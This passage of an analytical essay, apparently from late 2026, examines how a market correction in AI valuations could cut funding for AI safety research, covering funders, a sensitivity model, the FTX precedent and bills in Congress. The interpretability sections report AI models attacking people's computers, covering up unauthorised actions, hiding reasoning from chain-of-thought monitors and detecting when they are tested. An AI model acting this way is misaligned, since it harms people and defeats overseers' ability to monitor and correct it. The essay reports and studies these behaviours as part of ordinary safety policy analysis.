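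Some of the funders on this list get their money from the same people. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic. Both men were also among the first donors to Lightcone Commons. A research group can therefore have several funders and still depend heavily on one household. FAR.AI, for example, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Astralis is more independent because it pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

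Coefficient has grown in large part because of what it expects from AI. Its head of grantmaking for AI safety and biosecurity writes that AI may transform the world within a few years, and gives this as the first reason for moving faster. If progress slowed visibly, that reason would weaken, even if Tuna and Moskovitz were as rich as before. It would probably not disappear, because the same person thinks "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines". The most vulnerable grants would be those that make sense only if powerful AI is very close.

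The second reason is that Coefficient expects many new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well when it arrives. If those donors don't appear, some groups will have hired people whom nobody can keep paying. A fall in AI shares could keep the donors away, and so hurt organisations that have never received money from an AI company.

Grants that Coefficient has already made would soften the effect of a cut. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Groups like these would have time to adjust, but a new organisation looking for its first grant would notice a change within weeks.

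The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, could become another very large funder, but it has promised much more than it has given to safety. It says on its website that it will spend at least $1 billion over a year, as an early part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". The $1 billion also covers jobs and community programmes. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is therefore one of its least certain. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so it would be among the first funders to lose money if valuations fell.

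Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gives much less. It matters mostly to university researchers, who can apply when it announces a call for proposals. The foundation's wider AI programme focuses more on useful applications and faster progress than on safety, so it could move the money there if interest in safety fades. All three of its 2026 safety calls had closed by November, but it had not announced any winners.

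Individual funds also open and close while the field is growing. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5 million or $6 million a year, gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Another foundation announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have appeared.

### Giving that depends on a share price

Anthropic's staff and founders could eventually give away far more than all these funders combined. In the October filing, its seven founders repeated a pledge to give 80 percent of their shares to philanthropic causes. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counts about 1.69 billion founder shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom.

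The company has also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half the employees have joined a programme in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for every one they pledge. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares were worth about $76 billion at $95 a share, which implies about 800 million shares. The table shows what all these shares would be worth at different prices.

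| Share price | Public Benefit Fund ($ billion) | Employees' pledges and match ($ billion) | Founders' pledges ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (first trade, 19 November) | 94 | 89 | 151 |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | 74 | 70 | 119 |
| $83.00 (price of the offering) | 70 | 66 | 112 |
| $58.76 (last private sale) | 50 | 47 | 79 |
| $49.80 (40 percent below the offering) | 42 | 40 | 67 |

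Each $1 change in the share price adds or removes about $3 billion. The board may also add another 2 percent of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50 percent above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the $83 offering price. The first addition would then come at about $124.50 a share. If the shares fell 40 percent from the offering price, they would have to rise 150 percent to reach that level, so a slump would delay additions to the fund as well as reduce the value of its existing holding.

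Hardly any of this wealth pays for safety research today. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can then put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. They may also prefer other causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities for the very poor and for animals preparing for the same money. The Public Benefit Fund may also give some of its money directly to groups of people affected by AI.

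If the owners gave even 1 percent of the shares in the table to AI safety, the gift would be worth about $2.5 billion at the offering price, more than Manifund expects from all philanthropy in 2026. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore reduce future funding much more than current funding.

Tuna and Moskovitz have partly separated themselves from this source. They were early investors in Anthropic too, but moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. When Coefficient invests in an AI company, it now usually gives the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect. This makes its giving less sensitive to AI companies' share prices, though the couple's original fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which is also spending heavily on AI.

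### Public money

Estimates differ on whether governments or philanthropies spend more on AI safety research. EA Crux Project puts government spending at $100 million to $200 million in 2025, below philanthropy. *A genealogy of AI safety* says government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may have been true for a year or two, if one counts the full budgets of new national institutes. But the same analysis finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, which AI companies research extensively, so its data clearly leave out a lot of spending. After Coefficient's recent growth, philanthropy is almost certainly ahead.

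Britain's main public body is the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and grew out of a government taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million. It runs the Alignment Project, a joint fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. A government fund like this can lose money when companies cut back, even if ministers protect their own share. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is modelled on DARPA, announced £59 million for a programme on mathematical guarantees of AI safety. It also joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a call worth up to $10 million for research on safety when many AI systems interact.

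In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which scored DARPA's speech recognition tests in the 1980s, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. CAISI is now working with DARPA and the NSF on AI Forge, which pays American universities to study interpretability, control and reliability. Each award is about $1.5 million for one year, so a university that wins one has to find money for the following year.

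The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. It mainly regulates rather than funds research, but it needs people who can evaluate models, and companies need research to show that they comply. Its duties are written into law, and the EU sets its budget in seven-year plans, the next of which is due to start in 2028. A change of mood would therefore take longer to affect it than to affect CAISI, because Congress votes on American agencies' funding every year.

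These governments respond to politics, though none ties its safety budget to share prices. Early in 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and a few months later the American government renamed its institute CAISI, dropping "Safety". Both changes came while investors were still enthusiastic about AI. The new names suggested less interest in some of the risks that had led to the institutes' creation and more in national security and competitiveness. Researchers may be able to describe some of their work in those terms, as British AI researchers did under the Alvey Programme.

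### What a 40 percent fall in valuations might do

A simple model can combine these funders. Give each group a share of total funding, s, and a sensitivity, e, which is the percentage by which the group cuts its spending when AI valuations fall by 1 percent. Then:

fall in total funding = fall in valuations × (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃)

For example, a donor who keeps 80 percent of a fortune in AI shares and always gives away the same fraction of the fortune has a sensitivity of 0.8.

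Published estimates add up to about $1.34 billion in funding for AI safety research, of which philanthropy paid 42 percent, companies 41 percent, and governments and universities 17 percent. The company figure, $550 million, is the midpoint of EA Crux Project's range for 2025. The figure for governments and universities, $225 million, is the sum of its midpoints for those two groups. The philanthropy figure is Manifund's total of $566 million, because EA Crux Project's range of $150 million to $250 million must be too low, given that Coefficient alone committed $351 million.

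Nobody has measured the sensitivities, so these are assumptions: 0.5 for companies, 0.8 for philanthropy and 0 for governments and universities. If valuations fall by 40 percent:

fall in total funding = 40 × (0.41 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0) ≈ 22 percent

For 2026, EA Crux Project's growth rates imply about $800 million from companies and $350 million from governments and universities. Adding $1.85 billion from philanthropy brings the total to about $3 billion and raises philanthropy's share to 62 percent. The same fall in valuations then reduces total funding by 25 percent. The next table shows the results with different sensitivities.

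| Assumption | Companies | Philanthropy | Governments and universities | Fall with 2025 shares | Fall with 2026 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 22% | 25% |
| Donors have more money than they can place | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 12% | 10% |
| Companies protect safety work | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 17% | 22% |
| Both of these | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| Companies cut safety work first | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 38% | 36% |
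| Governments replace some of the loss | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 18% | 23% |

The result depends much more on the sensitivities than on the shares. The estimate of the companies' spending is the weakest of the three, but even if they spent $8 billion in 2026, ten times that estimate, the figure in the first row would fall only from 25 to 21 percent.

The shortage of grantmakers is a good argument for the second row. According to Coefficient, staff time is the main limit on its growth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an essay recruiting for its AI teams, adds that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and check projects for them. If donors want to give $10 billion a year but their advisers can find good uses for only $2 billion, the field gets $2 billion. It would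 still get $2 billion if the donors lost 40 percent of their wealth and cut their plans to $6 billion. Philanthropy's sensitivity therefore stays at zero until donors plan to give less than their advisers can handle.

This argument applies better to prospective donors than to current funders. A foundation that already spends everything its donors allow would have no spare money to absorb a loss. Prospective donors' spare money would help only if they were willing to take over grants that others had dropped. A fall in funding of 10 to 25 percent seems a reasonable guess for 2026, though it could be larger if companies treated safety research as optional.

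A 25 percent cut would be painful, especially for groups that had just expanded, but it would leave about $2.25 billion, two-thirds more than in 2025. The model also leaves out timing. Companies could cut funding within weeks, while a group in the first year of a three-year grant might lose no funding until the grant ran out.

The formula also works for lower expectations of AI, with different sensitivities. Suppose funders lowered their estimate of the chance that AI will transform the world within ten years from 50 percent to 30 percent, which is also a 40 percent fall. If philanthropists reduced their giving in proportion, and companies and governments by half as much, funding would drop by 32 percent with the 2026 shares. These sensitivities are guesses as well, but there are reasons to expect lower expectations to affect philanthropy more than a fall in share prices would. Coefficient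 nearly tripled its commitments in a year largely because its expectations had changed. Having more money than good projects can also protect a donor's giving when share prices fall, but not when the donor decides that the projects matter less.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety research lost a major funder within days in November 2022, the closest thing to a real test of a funding cut. Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had launched the FTX Future Fund that February, planning to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. On 10 November, as FTX was collapsing, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a court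 later sentenced Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud.

Some grantees had hired people or left jobs because the fund had promised them money it could no longer pay. Others had received their money but could not safely spend it, because the people handling the bankruptcy could ask for it back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, eventually agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. An ordinary fall in share prices would not force grantees to return money, since donors who become poorer cannot reclaim past gifts.

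Open Philanthropy, the remaining big funder, invited affected grantees to apply for replacement money, but it paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much more selective it needed to be. It also had less to give, because Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, which made its own donors poorer. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders* judges that other funders only partly filled the gap.

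The field as a whole recovered within about two years, measured by money paid out or promised. In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety, more than the Future Fund had committed to all its causes by September 2022. Measured against the $1 billion a year that the fund had hoped to reach, recovery took about four years. We can learn little from either figure about the people who lost grants in 2022, some of whom had probably found other work before funding recovered.

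The recovery was also helped by a sharp rise in interest in AI and its dangers after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. FTX had failed because of fraud, which gave nobody a reason to think less of AI. New donors and governments entered the field because they expected more from the technology. If a hype correction lowered those expectations, funding might take much longer to recover from the same loss.

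Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists learned from FTX's collapse not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety has more funders now than it did then, but Coefficient still provides about a third of the field's estimated $3 billion in funding for 2026. If Tuna and Moskovitz stopped giving, the field would lose more than it does in the model when valuations fall by 40 percent.

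## Whether a hype correction would weaken or strengthen safety work

In 1966 ALPAC concluded that nobody had produced useful unedited machine translations of general scientific text. No committee could reach a similar verdict on AI in 2026, because people and companies pay for AI systems, and the systems have solved many of the benchmarks that researchers built to stay difficult for years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) states that the most advanced systems had kept improving since July. It singles out agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and models that anyone can download.

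The money also comes from different sources. Three government agencies paid just under $20 million for machine translation up to 1965, and they could stop at any time. Sterling (2026) reports in *Bubble or Boom?* that four American technology companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. Even if prices have risen tenfold since the early 1960s, that is more than 3,000 times as much in a single year. An official review could not end this spending, because the companies do not need grants.

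A more important difference for safety research is that hardly anyone in 1966 feared machine translation, so when it was found not to work, there was no danger left to guard against. The Bank's officials mention recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and an agent that breaks into someone's computer does the same damage whether or not its maker earns a profit.

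A correction could still hit share prices, forecasts of when AI will match people, or particular claims that somebody tests and disproves.

### The bubble debate in late 2026

Most of the current doubts concern money. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) argues that revenue is real and growing fast, but may not grow fast enough to pay for the data centres that companies are building with borrowed money. If a data centre lasts five years and its lenders and shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year, companies that spend $740 billion need about $220 billion in the first year, after running costs. Of that, $148 billion covers wear and $74 billion goes to the lenders and shareholders. The owners could lose money even if customers doubled their use of AI. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for nine months, yet investors valued it at about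 $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

According to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026), some economists thought a fall had begun by September. In *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, Ma (2026) found Wall Street split in October over whether the latest warnings were another false alarm. One person Ma quotes did not know whether borrowing costs had already reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half a percentage point to get there.

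By late October the STAR 50, a Chinese index of mostly technology shares, had already fallen about 40 percent from its midyear peak, and investors had lost roughly $480 billion. Sterling notes that in the same weeks the four American companies told investors they planned to spend $720 billion or more.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week Anthropic went public, then regained part of it. On 1 October, Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, had warned of market shocks. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank at that time put AI debt issued during the year at about $450 billion. By late November the Bank estimated that the companies with the largest data centres had more than $4 trillion of debts and other commitments.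 It warned that these could come under strain if people expected less revenue from AI.

### Promises and warnings

Companies and many safety researchers both say that AI will soon be very powerful. Companies tell investors it will be able to transform the economy, while the researchers tell governments it will be able to cause a catastrophe. An official who finds that the companies' claim was inflated may stop believing the researchers' claim too, especially when one company makes both, as Anthropic does.

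Some of this doubt would be justified. Anyone who lowers their estimate of what AI will be able to do by 2030 should also lower their estimate of the harm it could do by then. But low profits are poor evidence of low capability. In its November report, the Bank of England warns about uncertain earnings from AI while still treating increasingly capable AI as a growing threat to the security of banks.

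Campaigners have begun to argue from events as well as forecasts. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter cites whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents with groups of AI agents. Its signatories include the research group FAR.AI, as well as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which would have reasons to want safer products even if AI never improved again. The letter also calls the risks "plausibly existential". A hype correction would probably weaken that claim but do little harm to the case for audits.

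The effect on safety work depends largely on what causes the correction. In remarks published on 9 November, Bailey said that AI investment could threaten financial stability if profits came late or the public lost trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits would embarrass the people who promised them. But if the public lost trust because of a serious accident, share prices might fall while warnings about AI's dangers gained credibility, and governments might then spend more on safety.

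### Teams that earn nothing

A company that is short of money cannot easily stop paying for its data centres. Suppose it earns $100 million a year and owes $60 million in leases, which leaves $40 million for staff and research. If its revenue falls by 20 percent, that budget halves to $20 million, unless the company can borrow. Researchers who study systems that do not exist yet would have to compete for that money with engineers whose work brings in customers.

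Commercial interests can also influence what a company asks of the government. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim attributes this to Anthropic's business interests. The company may also have wanted a bill that more members of Congress would vote for.

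On the other side, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), though mostly critical of Anthropic, counts the policy influence that comes from commercial success in the company's favour. It adds that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If so, safety researchers would lose a powerful ally if Anthropic's fortunes fell. How much they would lose depends on how Anthropic uses its influence, and the leaked draft is not encouraging.

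### Work that shares a name

Harvey Brooks feared in 1966 that agencies would drop computational linguistics along with machine translation. AI safety research now includes both testing chatbots before release and planning for machines more capable than people. A reviewer who rejected the forecasts behind the planning might cut the testing too.

Reviewers would prevent this if they followed Roger Needham's 1973 advice to the Science Research Council to judge projects and ignore the label. They can do so only if researchers explain what each project is for and whether it would still be worth doing if AI improved slowly. John Pierce gave a similar explanation for computational linguistics in his separate statement. The field kept its good reputation, but apparently never received a programme of the size he asked for. Such a statement will therefore probably protect researchers' reputation more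 than their funding.

### Time, computers and people

A correction could also help safety research. With less money, companies would build fewer data centres and train smaller models, and researchers would have longer to prepare for dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) clearly want that time. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, they praise one bill before Congress mainly because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

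The benefit must be weighed against the lost funding. Suppose dangerous systems are three years away and the field has $3 billion a year, so it will spend $9 billion before they arrive. A 25 percent cut leaves $2.25 billion a year, so the field would need four years to spend the same $9 billion. The correction would have to delay dangerous systems by at least a year to make up for the cut. With the 32 percent cut that might follow from lower expectations of AI, the delay would have to be about 17 months. Both figures understate the delay needed, because funding has been growing quickly and would probably have kept growing without a correction.

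Falling share prices may also do little to slow development. The big American companies still planned to spend over $700 billion after the Chinese market fell, and the Bank of England expects AI businesses to need even more finance in 2027. Researchers can also find ways to train better models on the computers they already have.

A correction is more likely to help safety work if it slows every company at once. CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead over competitors to pause and do alignment research. The essay predicts a lead of less than a month, which is too short for much research. A general slowdown would give safety researchers more time than any company could by pausing on its own.

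Computing might also become cheaper. If it makes up 30 percent of a research group's costs and the price halves, the group saves 15 percent of its budget, which would offset only part of a 25 percent funding cut. Everyone else would get the lower prices too. The Bank of England warns that downloadable models are becoming cheaper to run, and that criminals can remove their safeguards more easily than those of other models.

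Engineers who lost their jobs at AI companies might join safety groups, or they might move away or leave the field. After 1973, Harry Barrow took his experience with Edinburgh's robot to California, and Austin Tate turned down a grant and left AI for several years. A safety group could recruit these engineers only if it had money to hire during the slump, when its own donors might be cutting back.

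### Paying people to check claims

Funders who have grown sceptical of AI's promises may still pay for evidence. ALPAC recommended work on better ways to evaluate translations, and DARPA resumed funding speech recognition once an independent laboratory could score the systems. Safety researchers already have methods for testing AI companies' claims, so they could benefit if a hype correction made funders want more evidence.

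Some politicians now want this kind of checking. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants outsiders to check the companies' work. The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

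The most convincing argument that a correction would help safety work is that sceptical buyers would have more reason to want a company's claims audited. But auditors mostly test whether a model is safe rather than make it safer, so the money would go to evaluation and monitoring before alignment research. Auditors would also have to deal with models that can tell when someone is testing them.

### Safety research under the old tests

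ALPAC recommended that agencies fund research either for its scientific value or for early practical benefits, and Lighthill trusted research that stayed in contact with its users. The table applies these tests to five kinds of safety research. The entries are judgments, and "strong" in the third column means the work could teach scientists something even if nobody used it.

| Kind of research | Who could use it now | Value as science | Likely verdict |
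|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses | Companies that sell models | Weak | Passes as practical work |
| Monitoring models in use | Companies, auditors | Moderate | Passes as practical work |
| Better ways to evaluate models | Auditors, governments | Moderate | Passes on both grounds |
| Explaining completely how a neural network works | Few people directly | Strong | Passes only as science |
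| Controlling systems more capable than people | Nobody yet | Disputed | Fails as practical work, and might fail as science |

Anthropic has an example of the first kind. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an automated system to find inputs that get past its models' safeguards against chemical and biological weapons ("jailbreaks"). The system had to do at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a target date of 1 January 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success. The company compared the finished system with bounties it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October.

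This project would have done well on George Heilmeier's eight questions because it had a user, a deadline and a final exam. But Anthropic both set and marked the exam. ALPAC used outside raters for its main experiment on translation quality, and a sceptical funder would want something similar here.

Research on controlling systems more capable than people is in the same position as Lighthill's category B, because it cannot yet have users. Stuart Sutherland defended basic AI research on the grounds that people who must deliver a product have no time for general problems, and his argument applies here too. A reviewer might accept it and still ask how anyone would know that the research was making progress, and safety researchers do not yet have a good general answer.

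### What an eighteen-month test would drop

The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to understand neural networks completely, by breaking each network into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

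Lindsey's reasons concern how models are monitored, not share prices. Companies now monitor a model largely by reading its answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking internally, the people who monitor them need tools that read the network's internal activity.

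The team also investigates misconduct by AI systems. Some, including Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Explaining a network completely has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

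Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could try to solve directly (Smith et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Lighthill would probably have approved of both decisions, since the researchers now work closely with people who need their results. A strict 18-month test, however, would exclude attempts to explain a network completely, most work on mathematical guarantees of safety, and much of the theory of how a model acquires its goals. Lindsey's team applies the test less strictly and keeps some basic research on how models think and generalise from their training.

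The history of AI gives some idea of what research such a test would rule out. Prolog would have passed, since a working language followed within about a year of the proof method behind it, but backpropagation would have failed because it took twelve years to catch on. The test would also have stopped two expensive disappointments, Eurotra and the Fifth Generation project. Long-range research has a poor average record but has produced a few very important results, so a funder can more easily defend spending a small share of the budget on it than a large one.

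Short-term work also draws on earlier long-term work. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain networks completely before it built monitors, and probably learned things that a team with an 18-month limit would have missed. Sutherland had made the same point about Terry Winograd's program.

Both teams changed direction while AI companies were raising record sums. Long-term interpretability research may therefore depend more on universities and donors even without a correction. Donors would probably react more strongly than companies to lower expectations of AI, so the research could lose both company and donor support within a few years.

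### Safeguards

The safeguard with the best evidence is a second source of money, since many lines of research that survived the 1970s had one. But having several funders offers little protection if they all react to the same news, or if their money comes from the same donor, as it does for several safety funds backed by Dustin Moskovitz. A group would be safer if its funders were, for example, an AI company, a British government agency and a donor who owns no AI shares.

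Multi-year commitments protect research from cuts until they expire. ARPA's speech programme ran its full five years despite Heilmeier's wish to cut AI research, but ARPA did not renew it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins's professorship outlasted the bad decade in British AI. A two- or three-year grant, like those Redwood Research and Epoch AI have received, would have covered less than a third of that decade.

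Safety research might be better protected if its budget were separate from the work that makes AI more capable. DARPA cut its basic AI research in the same period that it gave up on its self-driving vehicle, which suggests that separate money might have helped. But a separate budget is easy to find and delete, and OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence team despite having promised it a share of computing power. A monitor that engineers have built into a product customers use is harder to remove. Long-range research probably needs money from outside the companies, while monitoring and testing may be safer inside the product budget.

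Modest claims have protected researchers' reputations better than their funding. Reviewers could hold Léon Dostert and Herbert Simon to their failed forecasts, but Harpy's builders met their targets and lost their funding anyway. A field that makes modest claims may also lose donations to other causes during a boom. Safety researchers can still limit the damage from a hype correction by separating evidence about present systems from forecasts about future ones, and by attaching a probability to each forecast. Anthropic's use of the phrase "moderate confidence" was a partial step toward this.

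Reviewers who know the field might not have changed either verdict. ALPAC had two former machine translation researchers and was still harsh, and the Defense Department's panel raised some of Lighthill's questions even though it included AI researchers. Expert reviewers are more useful for deciding what to keep, as ALPAC's members did when they supported computational linguistics. A review of AI safety would need people who can judge whether a monitor is useful, and someone with no project to defend.

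### The bills before Congress

A law could also keep some safety work going whatever happens to the market. Three bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
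|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. Liability gives a company a reason to spend money on safety even when its shares are falling, since a struggling company can least afford a large claim.

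The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes duties, penalties and emergency powers, but mentions no money for research. The bills might still create demand for research, because companies and evaluators would need methods that work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about an earlier proposal from OpenAI, whose most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. A company with a legal deadline might pay to develop such methods when it would otherwise have cut the work.

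Congress has not passed any of this. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts how Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after a discussion draft, which is very fast for Congress. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version of the FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

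Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would face most of its duties from September 2028, and a correction in between could reduce safety budgets before the law protected them. A correction could also weaken support for the bill if members of Congress decided that AI was less urgent than they had thought.

Government evaluators would need money from Congress every year. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks, so a crash might come when Congress had little to spare. Evaluation would depend less on the annual budget if a law made developers pay fees for it, as drug companies do for the review of new medicines.
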